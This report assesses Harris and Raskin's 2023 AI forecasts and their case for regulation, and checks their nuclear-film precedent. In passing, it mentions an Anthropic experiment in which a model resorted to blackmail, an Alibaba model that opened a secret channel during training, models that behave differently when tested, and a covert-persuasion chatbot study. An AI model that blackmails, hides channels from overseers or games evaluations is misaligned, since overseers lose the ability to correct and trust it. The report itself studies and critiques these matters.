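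A British bank's voice check had already failed in February 2023, when the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get into his account. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. The same winter, the news site 404 Media bought a convincing fake driving licence online for $15 and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check.

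OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voice authentication and that it was crazy for banks to still accept it. His remark supports Raskin's claim about the technology but contradicts his date, since some banks were evidently still relying on voice authentication two years after his forecast.

Raskin was right about where things were heading but said too soon that they had got there. To extend Harris's metaphor, a burglar who can pick a lock hasn't opened every door in the street, and most locks still keep most people out. Banks also combine a voice or a face with passwords, registered phones and limits on transfers. A voice alone now proves very little, though, so it is sensible to call back a relative who phones in distress asking for money.

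### Better than any known human at persuasion

Raskin imagined a training game, "AlphaPersuade", in which a model would practise persuasion on a copy of itself. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues have since made chatbots as much as 51% more persuasive through extra training, some of it based on records of which replies had changed real people's minds. Their study, published in Science in December 2025, had nearly 77,000 participants. The methods that made the bots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

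*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. In a test with real money, AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Donations are more convincing evidence of persuasion than stated opinions because they cost participants money.

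Raskin was right about the ability, but he called it "completely possible with today's technology" in March 2023, and the demonstration came three years later.

He and Harris most feared secret persuasion by a trusted companion, but the evidence suggests that such persuasion has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

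| Type of persuasion | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points |

The open persuader probably did so much better because it could spend the whole conversation on the best arguments and answer every objection, while the hidden one had to wait for the topic to come up and then be subtle.

The experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, far less than the six years of friendship Raskin describes. People may also be more loyal to a party than to a view on economic policy, or trust a companion more if they chose it. And a one-point shift could matter in a close race if a company did this to everybody. Even so, the effect was tiny in what is the closest thing to a direct test of Raskin's mechanism.

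The experiment also poses a policy problem for Harari's rule that an AI must identify itself. The rule makes sense against fraud, but the AI persuaded people even though nobody hid that it was an AI.

### The race for intimacy

Harris and Raskin expected whichever chatbot had the "primary intimate relationship in your life" to win the "race to intimacy". Their example, Replika, was a companion chatbot that had already been on sale for years, so they were predicting that a niche use of chatbots would become a major one.

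Teenagers took up AI companions quickly. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, such as practising conversation, emotional support, friendship or romance. These figures include people who treated a general chatbot as a companion. Four in five users still spent more time with their human friends than with AI companions.

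Elon Musk's xAI launched animated companions in July 2025, including a flirtatious anime character. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o the next month, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some complained as if they had lost a friend. Companion chatbots have since led to lawsuits and new laws.

But most people do not use chatbots mainly for company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, classified messages from ordinary users and put only 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% under games and role-play. Far more messages were about practical advice, information and writing.

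Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even 1.9% would be roughly 340 million a week about their relationships and feelings, on one service. Classifying messages by topic may also miss people who ask for recipes every evening because they have nobody else to talk to.

AI companies are competing for intimacy with users, and Harris and Raskin saw this before most politicians had heard of companion chatbots. They were less right about how a company wins that race. ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot mainly by being useful, and intimacy developed as people got into the habit of using it.

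### AI that makes stronger AI

"Nukes don't make stronger nukes," Raskin said. "But AI makes stronger AI." The evidence for this in 2023 was thin. Raskin described a model that generated its own training data and kept the examples that improved its test score, and another that made a quarter of the programs it worked on 2.5 times faster. He acknowledged that nobody had fully applied the second method to the model's own code, but still told the audience that AI had "just crossed a very important threshold" and that progress was heading for a "double exponential curve".

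An ordinary exponential doubles in a fixed time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In a double exponential, the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

For a couple of years, AI gave its makers modest help. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do real tasks on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each task. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed that AI had sped them up.

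In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. By then, OpenAI's agents were doing more of its research work than its human staff, measured in workdays.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) uses figures that OpenAI published for its base models to track their loss, the average penalty for mispredicting the next word. METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Forecasters using the usual scaling laws would have expected a slowdown.

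This is the best evidence yet for Raskin's curve, but it does not establish that AI made loss fall faster, since human researchers may have had good ideas of their own. A double exponential would also require the speeding up to continue, and this is only one speed-up.

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a September 2026 warning from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and urged governments to act.

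Raskin's claim that "AI makes stronger AI" was premature as a description of March 2023, but as a warning about 2026 it was one of the best things in the talk. He identified the right feedback loop three years before it had much effect.

### Mathematics, and the trouble with experts

In 2021 professional forecasters competed for $30,000 in prizes by predicting, among other things, how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 52% accuracy in four years, but AI passed 50% in less than a year. Raskin described this accurately. He also said that AI would probably reach expert level on such tests, "probably 100%", by the end of 2023.

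It got close in August 2023, when researchers reported 84% on this set with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to check its answers. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95%, beating the 90% that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad had once scored on a sample of the problems. Raskin's forecast was roughly a year too early, while the professionals' forecasts had been too late by much more.

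AI then went well beyond school competitions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a famous open question about how hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

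In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked their respondents when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The combined forecast was 27 years, but it took three.

Those respondents came from the same research community as the people behind the extinction figure, and were surveyed in the same way. Harris and Raskin told their audience that even experts are poor at predicting AI, which weakens their own call for alarm at what experts had predicted. A community that was wrong by more than two decades about mathematics, a subject many of its members know well, may be just as wrong about extinction, and nobody can say whether its estimate is too high or too low. The mistake about mathematics does suggest that researchers expected to have more time than they really had, which is a good reason to prepare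 sooner but doesn't make the 10% any more reliable.

### The forecasts graded

| Claim in 2023 | Date implied | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 will be "the last human election" | Elections after 2024 | No sign that computing power decided the 2026 midterms; 2028 is still to come | Wrong so far |
| All checks of identity by voice, image or video break | 2023 | Fakes beat many individual checks, but some banks still accepted voices in 2025 | Early |
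| AI can become better than any known human at persuasion | Possible in 2023 | AI beat debate champions and professional canvassers in 2026; covert persuasion barely worked | Right about the ability, early on the date |
| Companies will race for intimacy with users | None | Companions spread widely among teenagers, though most chatbot use is practical | Right |
| AI makes stronger AI | Already under way in 2023 | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026 | Early |
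| Progress becomes a "double exponential" | None | Loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026, but they named no measure | Too vague to test |
| AI reaches expert level on competition mathematics | 2023 | About 84% in 2023 and 95% in 2024 | Early, by about a year |

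## How is pressure supposed to speed up regulation?

A correct forecast is useless if nobody acts on it. Harris and Raskin think society had plenty of warning about social media and still acted too late, so they have tried to explain what would make companies and governments act sooner on AI. Their explanation, spread over talks and interviews from 2023 to 2026, has five steps:

1. A technology that confers power starts a race. This was one of their "rules of technology" in 2023.
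2. No single company can stop the race. Harris told the 2023 audience that "None of them can stop it on their own", according to The Singju Post.
3. Rules come too late once society depends on the technology. They wanted to reach AI "before it becomes entangled in our society".
4. People who see clearly where the race leads can create common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Harris's slogan for this in 2025 was "Clarity generates agency."
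5. Agreement becomes possible once people fear a loss they would all share more than they fear losing to a rival. That is when "the race changes", as Harris put it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

Harris and Raskin ended the 2023 talk by asking for a negotiated agreement but said little then about why competitors would sign one. They answer that question with the last two steps.

### Why seeing clearly is not enough

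In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris described the AI race as a self-reinforcing cycle. A company launches an impressive model and attracts users. It uses its user numbers to raise money from investors, which it spends on chips and researchers. It also uses the users' conversations as training data for a better model. A company that drops out loses all of these advantages to its competitors.

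Raskin gives the launch of ChatGPT as an example. He told Masters of Scale that Google was holding back a chatbot at least as good, and that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because it had heard Anthropic might release a model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's caution only made it lose its lead. Harris said on NBC in March 2023 that "the race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," according to *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*.

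Harris looks at incentives to see where a race leads. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) distinguished the "possible" of a technology from the "probable". The possible is the good it could do, such as giving everyone a voice or finding new antibiotics. The probable is what companies will do with it, given how they make money and whom they have to beat. He also distinguished "inevitable" from "difficult". If people call the race inevitable, nobody tries to stop it and they turn out to be right, but if they call stopping it difficult, they may still look for a way.

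The first contrast is a useful correction to product launches, which focus on what is possible. But if incentives decide what happens, seeing the danger clearly will not change much unless it also changes the incentives. For example, Harris and Raskin say that after a screening of the documentary *The AI Doc*, a woman who coaches the head of a major AI company told them that her client agrees about the danger and asks what one person can do. The chief executive is still in the race despite seeing where it leads.

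They also believe that time is short, and people's dependence on AI is only one reason. Harris borrows the idea of an "intelligence curse" from the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. A government funded by oil can neglect its people because it does not need their work or their taxes. If most economic growth came from AI, ordinary people everywhere could lose their bargaining power in the same way. In April 2026 Harris said people had 12 to 24 months to secure their political power, according to The Singju Post. A podcast had promoted an interview with him the previous November under the title "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes", and in mid-2026 Raskin said 12 to 18 months. All three estimates are compatible with late 2027, but neither man has shown how he arrived at his. The US government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's incomes and wages, so it is unlikely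 to stop needing those taxes that soon.

### Public and private pressure

Harris says that when he approached people in the AI laboratories in 2023, they told him to get governments to set limits. Officials in Washington told him they were dysfunctional and could not act "until the public demand is there". He and Raskin therefore try to create that demand while also trying to influence the people in charge.

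The public campaign relies mainly on films, and the Center asks viewers to call their representatives or join the Human Movement, a campaign it is incubating. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for viewers of the documentary, lists the movement's seven principles, which include proof of safety from AI builders and limits agreed between countries. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Raskin told listeners to find out which politicians were taking money from Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the AI industry, and vote against them. He put AI companies' spending on the elections at $190 million.

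Harris also wants people to keep talking about AI. He says that audiences grasp the danger during a presentation but have snapped back to normal life a week later, so he suggests that friends share AI news in a WhatsApp group. Anyone can also join what he calls humanity's "collective immune system" by objecting when somebody says the AI race is inevitable.

Harris thinks most people already agree with him but do not realise how many others do. He points to a declaration by 46 organisations, from church groups to AI safety groups, with support from figures as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the nonprofit behind it, reported that 83% of Americans in its polling agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". It was also spending up to $8 million on advertising in five states. The consensus is real, but it covers only a general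 principle. People who agree that humanity must stay in control may disagree about whether that requires a ban, a licence or nothing new, and a legislature has to vote on a specific measure.

In their private campaign, Harris and Raskin try to reach people who could act without waiting for an election. They began with the 2023 briefings, and that September they attended a closed Senate forum with the heads of the big technology companies. Raskin remembers that they were the only people there who understood both the technology and its incentives. That is unfair to Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, who study the harms of AI systems and were also there. More recently, Raskin says, the Center has been talking to the Vatican, and Harris was there the week Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI.

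They ask their followers to do the same on a smaller scale by listing the five or ten most influential people they know and briefing each of them. Raskin's best example is the president of Iceland. He says somebody sent *The AI Doc* to the ten most powerful people they knew, and the president then got in touch and said, "I want to help." Raskin was delighted, because Reagan and Gorbachev had met in Reykjavik in 1986 to discuss nuclear weapons.

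The story rests on Raskin's account. He did not name the sender or describe anything the president had done since, and the presidency is largely ceremonial. It is a believable example of how a film can reach a head of state through one acquaintance, but not yet of anyone regulating AI.

Raskin thinks that many leaders have not heard the evidence. At the United Nations, he described cases of AI misbehaviour and asked who already knew about them. Two or three people in an audience of 100 or 200 raised their hands, which suggests that briefings are worthwhile. But Harris has said that people at the White House knew about Anthropic's blackmail experiment and dismissed it, so telling powerful people about a danger does not always alarm them.

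Employees can put pressure on their own company. FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Harris says he has heard that a fifth of Anthropic's staff would vote to pause immediately, but he is protecting his source, so nobody can check the figure.

Google's employees had shown what such pressure can do in 2018, when thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits resistance of this kind with getting Google out of a programme, but adds that such victories are still scattered and local. The Pentagon simply carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, just as Harris and Raskin's second step predicts. (The same article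 makes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit a cause of San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. The city passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest, so campaigners' stories about what worked need checking.)

Raskin's advice to a worried company is therefore to "reach up and out". In his example, Mark Zuckerberg saw in 2007 that a race for attention was coming. If Zuckerberg had refused to take part, someone else would have won, so Raskin says he should have brought the other companies, the app stores and the government together to agree on design standards. Harris heard something similar from a co-founder of Anthropic, who said at a conference in 2025 that he was willing to endorse legal liability for AI products but needed other companies to do the same.

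### Two laboratories

The following example and its numbers were made up for this report and do not come from Harris and Raskin. Two laboratories each choose whether to race or slow down. If only one races, it gets 10 points and the other gets 0. If both slow down, each gets 6, and if both race, each gets 3. But if either races, there is some chance of a disaster that would hurt both, so each laboratory subtracts 100 times its own estimate of that chance from its points.

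| Believed chance of disaster | Choice | Score if the other slows | Score if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Race | 8 | 1 |
| 2% | Slow down | 6 | −2 |
| 5% | Race | 5 | −2 |
| 5% | Slow down | 6 | −5 |

At 2%, each laboratory does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, although they would each score 6 if both slowed down. At 5%, each laboratory does better by making the same choice as the other. Both slowing down and both racing are then stable, because neither laboratory gains by changing its choice alone.

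Harris is right that the race changes when people fear shared loss enough. In this example, that happens when they put the danger at 4%, because the extra 4 points from racing alone no longer make up for it. But greater fear only makes agreement possible, and two laboratories that both put the danger at 5% can still end up racing because each expects the other to.

A laboratory that believes 5% has to decide how far to trust its rival. If *q* is the chance that the rival will slow down, its average scores are

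slowing down: 6*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 5

racing: 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2

Slowing down is better only if *q* is above 75%. If the laboratory believed 10% instead, *q* would only have to be above 33%, so more fear can make up for less trust. Common knowledge matters because two frightened chief executives who each think the other is relaxed will both race, but they may stop if each learns how frightened the other is.

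Slowing down alone never pays, at any level of fear, because the other laboratory's racing exposes both to the disaster anyway and the cautious one also gives up 3 points. (This depends on a second racer adding no danger. If competition makes both laboratories careless, and one of them could cut the risk by more than three percentage points by dropping out, it should drop out alone.)

Suppose one laboratory believes 5% and the other still believes 2%. The unworried laboratory scores 8 by racing against a rival that has slowed down, so it races. The worried laboratory expects this and races too. The unworried laboratory might even say it believes 5%, sign an agreement, and race in secret. Since nobody can inspect a belief, each laboratory needs a way to verify what the other is doing. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing had this in mind when they asked for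 tools for slowing down deliberately.

A law could get laboratories to slow down without changing what anyone believes. If a government fined each laboratory 5 points for racing, even one that saw no danger would do better to slow down. But inspectors would have to catch the laboratories that raced, and if they caught only half, the fine would have to be 10 points to have the same effect.

Harris sees another obstacle. He told Sam Harris that each side in the nuclear stand-off could assume the other did not want to die. But he thinks some AI leaders have accepted the possible end of humanity and would at least like to have built whatever replaces it. In the example, a leader who believed in a 10% chance of disaster, but minded it only a fifth as much, would subtract 2 points and behave like one who believed the chance was 2%. Harris is guessing at what these people subconsciously want, and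 Raskin says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would slow down if enough others did. But Harris's conclusion does not depend on his guess. If a few leaders underrate a danger to everybody, for whatever reason, everybody else has grounds to change those leaders' incentives by law.

### What they asked for in 2023

Near the end of the 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin passed on what they said AI safety experts had told them would help:

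- Companies should selectively slow the public deployment of large language models, but not their research.
- A developer should check who its customers are before giving them access to a new model, as banks do before opening an account.
- A developer should be liable for damage its model does, even if somebody leaked the model.
- Developers should have to prove that their models are safe.

They also wanted a televised discussion between the heads of the laboratories, safety experts and civic groups.

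These requests would slow the race to release AI much more than the race to build it. Harris presented this as an advantage, since America could do its research "as fast as possible" and stay ahead of China. Yet Raskin had just told the same audience that AI makes stronger AI, which gives a company a reason to race in private. The Alibaba model that Harris now often cites opened its secret channel during training, so a limit on deployment would not have prevented that. By April 2026 Harris was asking for more, including prison for anyone who lets an AI repeatedly improve itself with no human involved.

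Liability for ordinary damages will not deter AI companies if, as Raskin argues, they treat lawsuits as "irrelevant collateral damage" next to the prize of getting to advanced AI first. Similarly, a fine of 1 point would not have stopped either laboratory in the example. Liability would still compensate victims, and it could deter a toy maker or a bank that builds a product on someone else's model and isn't competing for that prize.

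### Would China win?

Harris and Raskin raised this objection themselves in 2023 and answered that releasing technology carelessly weakens a society, so it makes America lose to China. They said the Chinese government did not trust language models and was keeping them from the public. They also argued that Chinese developers copied American models, especially when companies gave them away, so slower American releases would slow China too, and that export controls on chips were already holding China back.

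Some of this soon went out of date. Chinese rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, and Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone at the end of that month. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since released powerful models for free, so China depends much less on American releases.

Their more recent answer, that there is no point in winning a race to something nobody can control, is better. Harris says that in the contest between America and China, "AI will win". He adds that the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in control, so it has its own reasons to avoid an AI that escapes. Raskin calls China the "easiest excuse" and says the two countries are in different races, because America is trying to build the most powerful AI while China is trying to deploy AI in the most useful way.

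Harris also cites cases of enemies cooperating. India and Pakistan kept to a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers through several wars, though India suspended it in 2025. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement didn't provide for inspections. An AI agreement would also be harder to check than a river treaty, because it is easier to measure a river than to find out what the chips in a data centre are calculating.

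The objection is weak against many of the rules that Harris and Raskin want. America would not fall behind by keeping manipulative chatbots away from children, and Harris points out that China restricts chatbots that imitate people. The objection is strong against an American freeze on developing more capable models. In the example, if both laboratories believe 2% and only the American one has to slow down, it scores −2 and its Chinese rival scores 8. To avoid that result, both governments have to fear the race and be able to check on each other. Raskin said in mid-2026 that cooperation on AI had been on the agenda when Donald Trump last met Xi, but that he did not know what had come of it.

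### Can regulators see far enough ahead?

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and this entanglement makes changing it slow and expensive.

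Harris accepts the second half and rejects the first. He calls it a "myth" that nobody can know where a technology is heading, because incentives reveal the direction, if not the details. This reasoning has some merit, because it led the pair to predict the race for intimacy, but it also led Raskin to predict the "last human election". Incentives suggest where to look for trouble, but a regulator also has to decide which products to restrict, by how much, and what evidence would justify lifting the restriction.

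Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, that could mean releasing a model to a few thousand people before a few hundred million, requiring companies to report accidents, and putting expiry dates on new rules. Slower deployment fits this advice, and it does not require anyone to predict the future. But outside users discover abilities that developers have missed, and a very slow release would delay those discoveries.

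Harris and Raskin also overstate how final entanglement is. Americans already depended on cars when the government required seat belts in new ones from 1968, and on leaded petrol when it began to phase that out in the 1970s. Harris himself celebrates the countries that are banning social media for children, long after the platforms became part of children's lives. Late rules are possible, but people suffer in the meantime, as they did for half a century with lead. Regulation would literally be too late only for a harm that nobody can reverse, such as losing control of a very powerful AI.

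### Rules made in alarm

Alarmed legislators may write bad rules, or aim them at the wrong target. The technology journalist Paris Marx, interviewed in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026), believes that science fiction is distracting people from harms that AI already does. The rules may also suit the largest companies. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accuses AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control the rules meant to restrain them. She thinks they should instead answer for harm under existing laws.

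Harris responds to the worry about haste by arguing that waiting would be worse. If governments do not act now, they will act after a disaster, which he compares to Chernobyl, and people who have just lived through a disaster are unlikely to legislate calmly. This is a good argument for starting early, but it is harder to reconcile with his deadlines. A legislature that believes it has 12 to 24 months to save democracy will not spend much of that time on hearings and amendments.

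Harris conceded much of the objection that regulation could favour large firms in his TED talk, where he described two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, which he calls "Let It Rip", everybody gets AI without limits and the result is chaos. In the second, "Lock It Down", governments trust only a few approved companies with AI, and those companies or the state gain enormous power. He wants a "narrow path" between the two, where anyone with power over AI has matching responsibility.

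Whether a rule keeps to the narrow path depends on how legislators write it. A $20 million safety test would be a minor expense for a company that raises billions, but it would put a start-up with ten employees out of business. Legislators can avoid this by requiring the test only for the most capable models, which few small firms can afford to train. Liability favours large firms less, because it costs a company little until its product hurts someone. It is also close to what Gebru is asking for.

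Regulators also need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Raskin answers that the person who designs the best engine isn't necessarily the best person to lay out roads and street signs. Parents and psychologists, for example, can judge at least as well as engineers whether a chatbot should pose as a child's friend. But his argument is weaker for deciding how to test a model that may behave differently when it detects the test. Unless a government hires people qualified to work at these companies, it will end up asking the companies how to do the testing.

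## Did pressure work on nuclear weapons and social media?

Harris and Raskin cite two cases in which they think people saw a danger clearly and changed course. The first involves *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that the American network ABC broadcast in November 1983 and that inspired *The AI Doc*. The second is the recent spread of laws to keep children off social media.

By their account, about 100 million Americans watched the film on one night. It left President Ronald Reagan depressed and convinced that nobody could win a nuclear war, and arms control with the Soviet Union followed. In the 2023 talk, Harris added that Soviet television showed the film in 1987 and that this helped the two countries understand their common fate.

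Harris and Raskin get some details about the film wrong. Raskin told Masters of Scale that it came out in 1982 and was the most watched television event in history, but it aired in 1983. The audience figure is right, according to the media historian Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, and it was a record for a television film. But the last episode of the comedy M\*A\*S\*H drew more viewers that year, nearly 106 million. Harris told Sam Harris that ABC showed the film on a Tuesday, according to The Singju Post, but it aired on a Sunday.

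Raskin makes a more important mistake about the outcome when he says the film "created the space for the Reykjavik accords", because there were no such accords. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, and left without an agreement. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, four years after the broadcast.

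### What Reagan wrote

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public saw it. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that day that the film was "powerfully done" and "left me greatly depressed". He thought America had "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

In a 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin quoted Reagan's reaction to the film as doing "all we can to see that we never have nuclear war". He left out Reagan's other conclusion, which was to keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

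Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the government had to keep doing what it was doing. Straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that it showed nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades.

Harris and Raskin have better support in Reagan's memoir, where he described the film as part of his thinking about nuclear war. But according to Overpeck, Reagan responded by speeding up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned missile shield. He also went ahead with putting new American missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

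Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982, before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Raskin has a more careful version of the story, in which Reagan already knew about the danger but acted differently after the film made him face it. That is possible, and it fits Reagan's diary better than the claim that the film changed his mind.

The Reykjavik talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on SDI, Reagan's planned missile shield, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. If the film made Reagan keener on the shield, it may have helped to prevent the agreement that Raskin credits it with.

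### What the viewers thought

Several groups of researchers used the broadcast to measure how a frightening film affects a large audience. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) interviewed people before and after it and found that the film did more to make people think about nuclear war than to change their views on defence policy.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys on the night *The Day After* aired, some before the film and some after it. Many people had expected a large shift in public attitudes, and the study's subtitle calls the results "unexpected". Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll found the same level of support for a nuclear freeze after the film as before. In another poll, people who had watched it were more supportive of Reagan's nuclear policies and thought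 war less likely.

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and questioned the same people again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They presented their findings as contrary to the impression from opinion polls. The two may be compatible, because a film can make people think about a danger without changing which policy they support.

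The polls also had little room to find a rise. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982. Small shifts are hard to detect as well: if researchers question 500 people before a film and a different 500 after it, and support is around 80%, the margin of error for the change is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points.

Many viewers judged the film by what they already believed. A television news programme followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides, and both thought the film was against deterrence. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called it a slap in the face to complacent people.

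Americans' fear of nuclear war had probably peaked before they saw it. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) averaged answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991. The share who thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable was about 40% in 1982, 39% in 1983 and 22.5% by 1991. The questions covered different periods and used different wording, so the one-point fall in 1983 means little, but the averages show no sign of a jump.

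Powell also describes research by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman that bears on Harris's slogan that clarity generates agency. They found that high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war tended to take more interest in politics, while those who thought annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive tended to take less. Campaigners in 1983 feared causing the second response, so they set up discussion groups and telephone lines to give viewers something to do.

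The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, hoped it would stop Reagan from winning re-election, according to Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*. Reagan carried 49 of the 50 states a year later.

### The other causes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up intermediate-range missiles on land |
| June 1982 | At least 500,000 people march against nuclear weapons in New York |
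| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO practises releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 23 November 1983 | The Soviet Union walks out of talks as American missiles arrive in Europe |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan stresses the two countries' "common interests" in a speech |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
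| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit ends without agreement |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

The best case that the film influenced policy concerns the weeks between October 1983 and January 1984. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan reversed his Soviet policy in this period because several events affected him deeply, including the film, the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, and a war scare over Able Archer. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, also lists the film among the events that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

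The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, a review of Fischer's book, replies that Reagan had planned the change for years. He believed that America should rebuild its strength before negotiating, and he began the January speech by declaring that it had rebuilt its defences. The treaty partly supports this reading, because Reagan had proposed its main idea in 1981. But a plan to negotiate eventually does not explain why he changed his tone that winter, and the film may have affected the timing.

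The Able Archer exercise is a rival explanation, though historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A Soviet double agent told British intelligence that officials in Moscow saw the exercise as the prelude to an attack. The CIA's leaders dismissed the fear as propaganda for more than a year, but Reagan took it seriously, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) also describes him as worried by the time of the exercise. But Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, discounted the agent's effect on him, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

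Reagan's diary suggests that he did not need the agent's reports to worry about Soviet fears. In the entry where he dismissed the film as propaganda, he also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. He attended the Pentagon's briefing that same day and called it "a most sobering experience". Nobody can separate the effects of events this close together, but he seems to have taken the briefing more seriously than the film.

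The freeze movement already had the support of Catholic bishops, Protestant churches and celebrities before ABC showed the film, and its members used the broadcast to recruit. One group of doctors appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film and the response to it more than the film shaped the debate. The movement still did not get its freeze, which the Senate had rejected that autumn.

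Reagan's softer tone could not produce a treaty without a Soviet leader willing to sign one. Gorbachev was willing, and in February 1987 he agreed to negotiate a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without first settling the dispute over SDI. The film may have helped move Reagan towards negotiation, but Harris and Raskin overstate its role by presenting it as the turning point.

### A better nuclear precedent

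The dates also don't fit their wider nuclear comparison. In the 2023 talk, they said that people "woke up" to the nuclear age and created the United Nations and the Bretton Woods institutions, which manage international finance. But delegates met at Bretton Woods in July 1944 and signed the UN Charter in June 1945. The first nuclear test was in July 1945, so neither was a response to the bomb.

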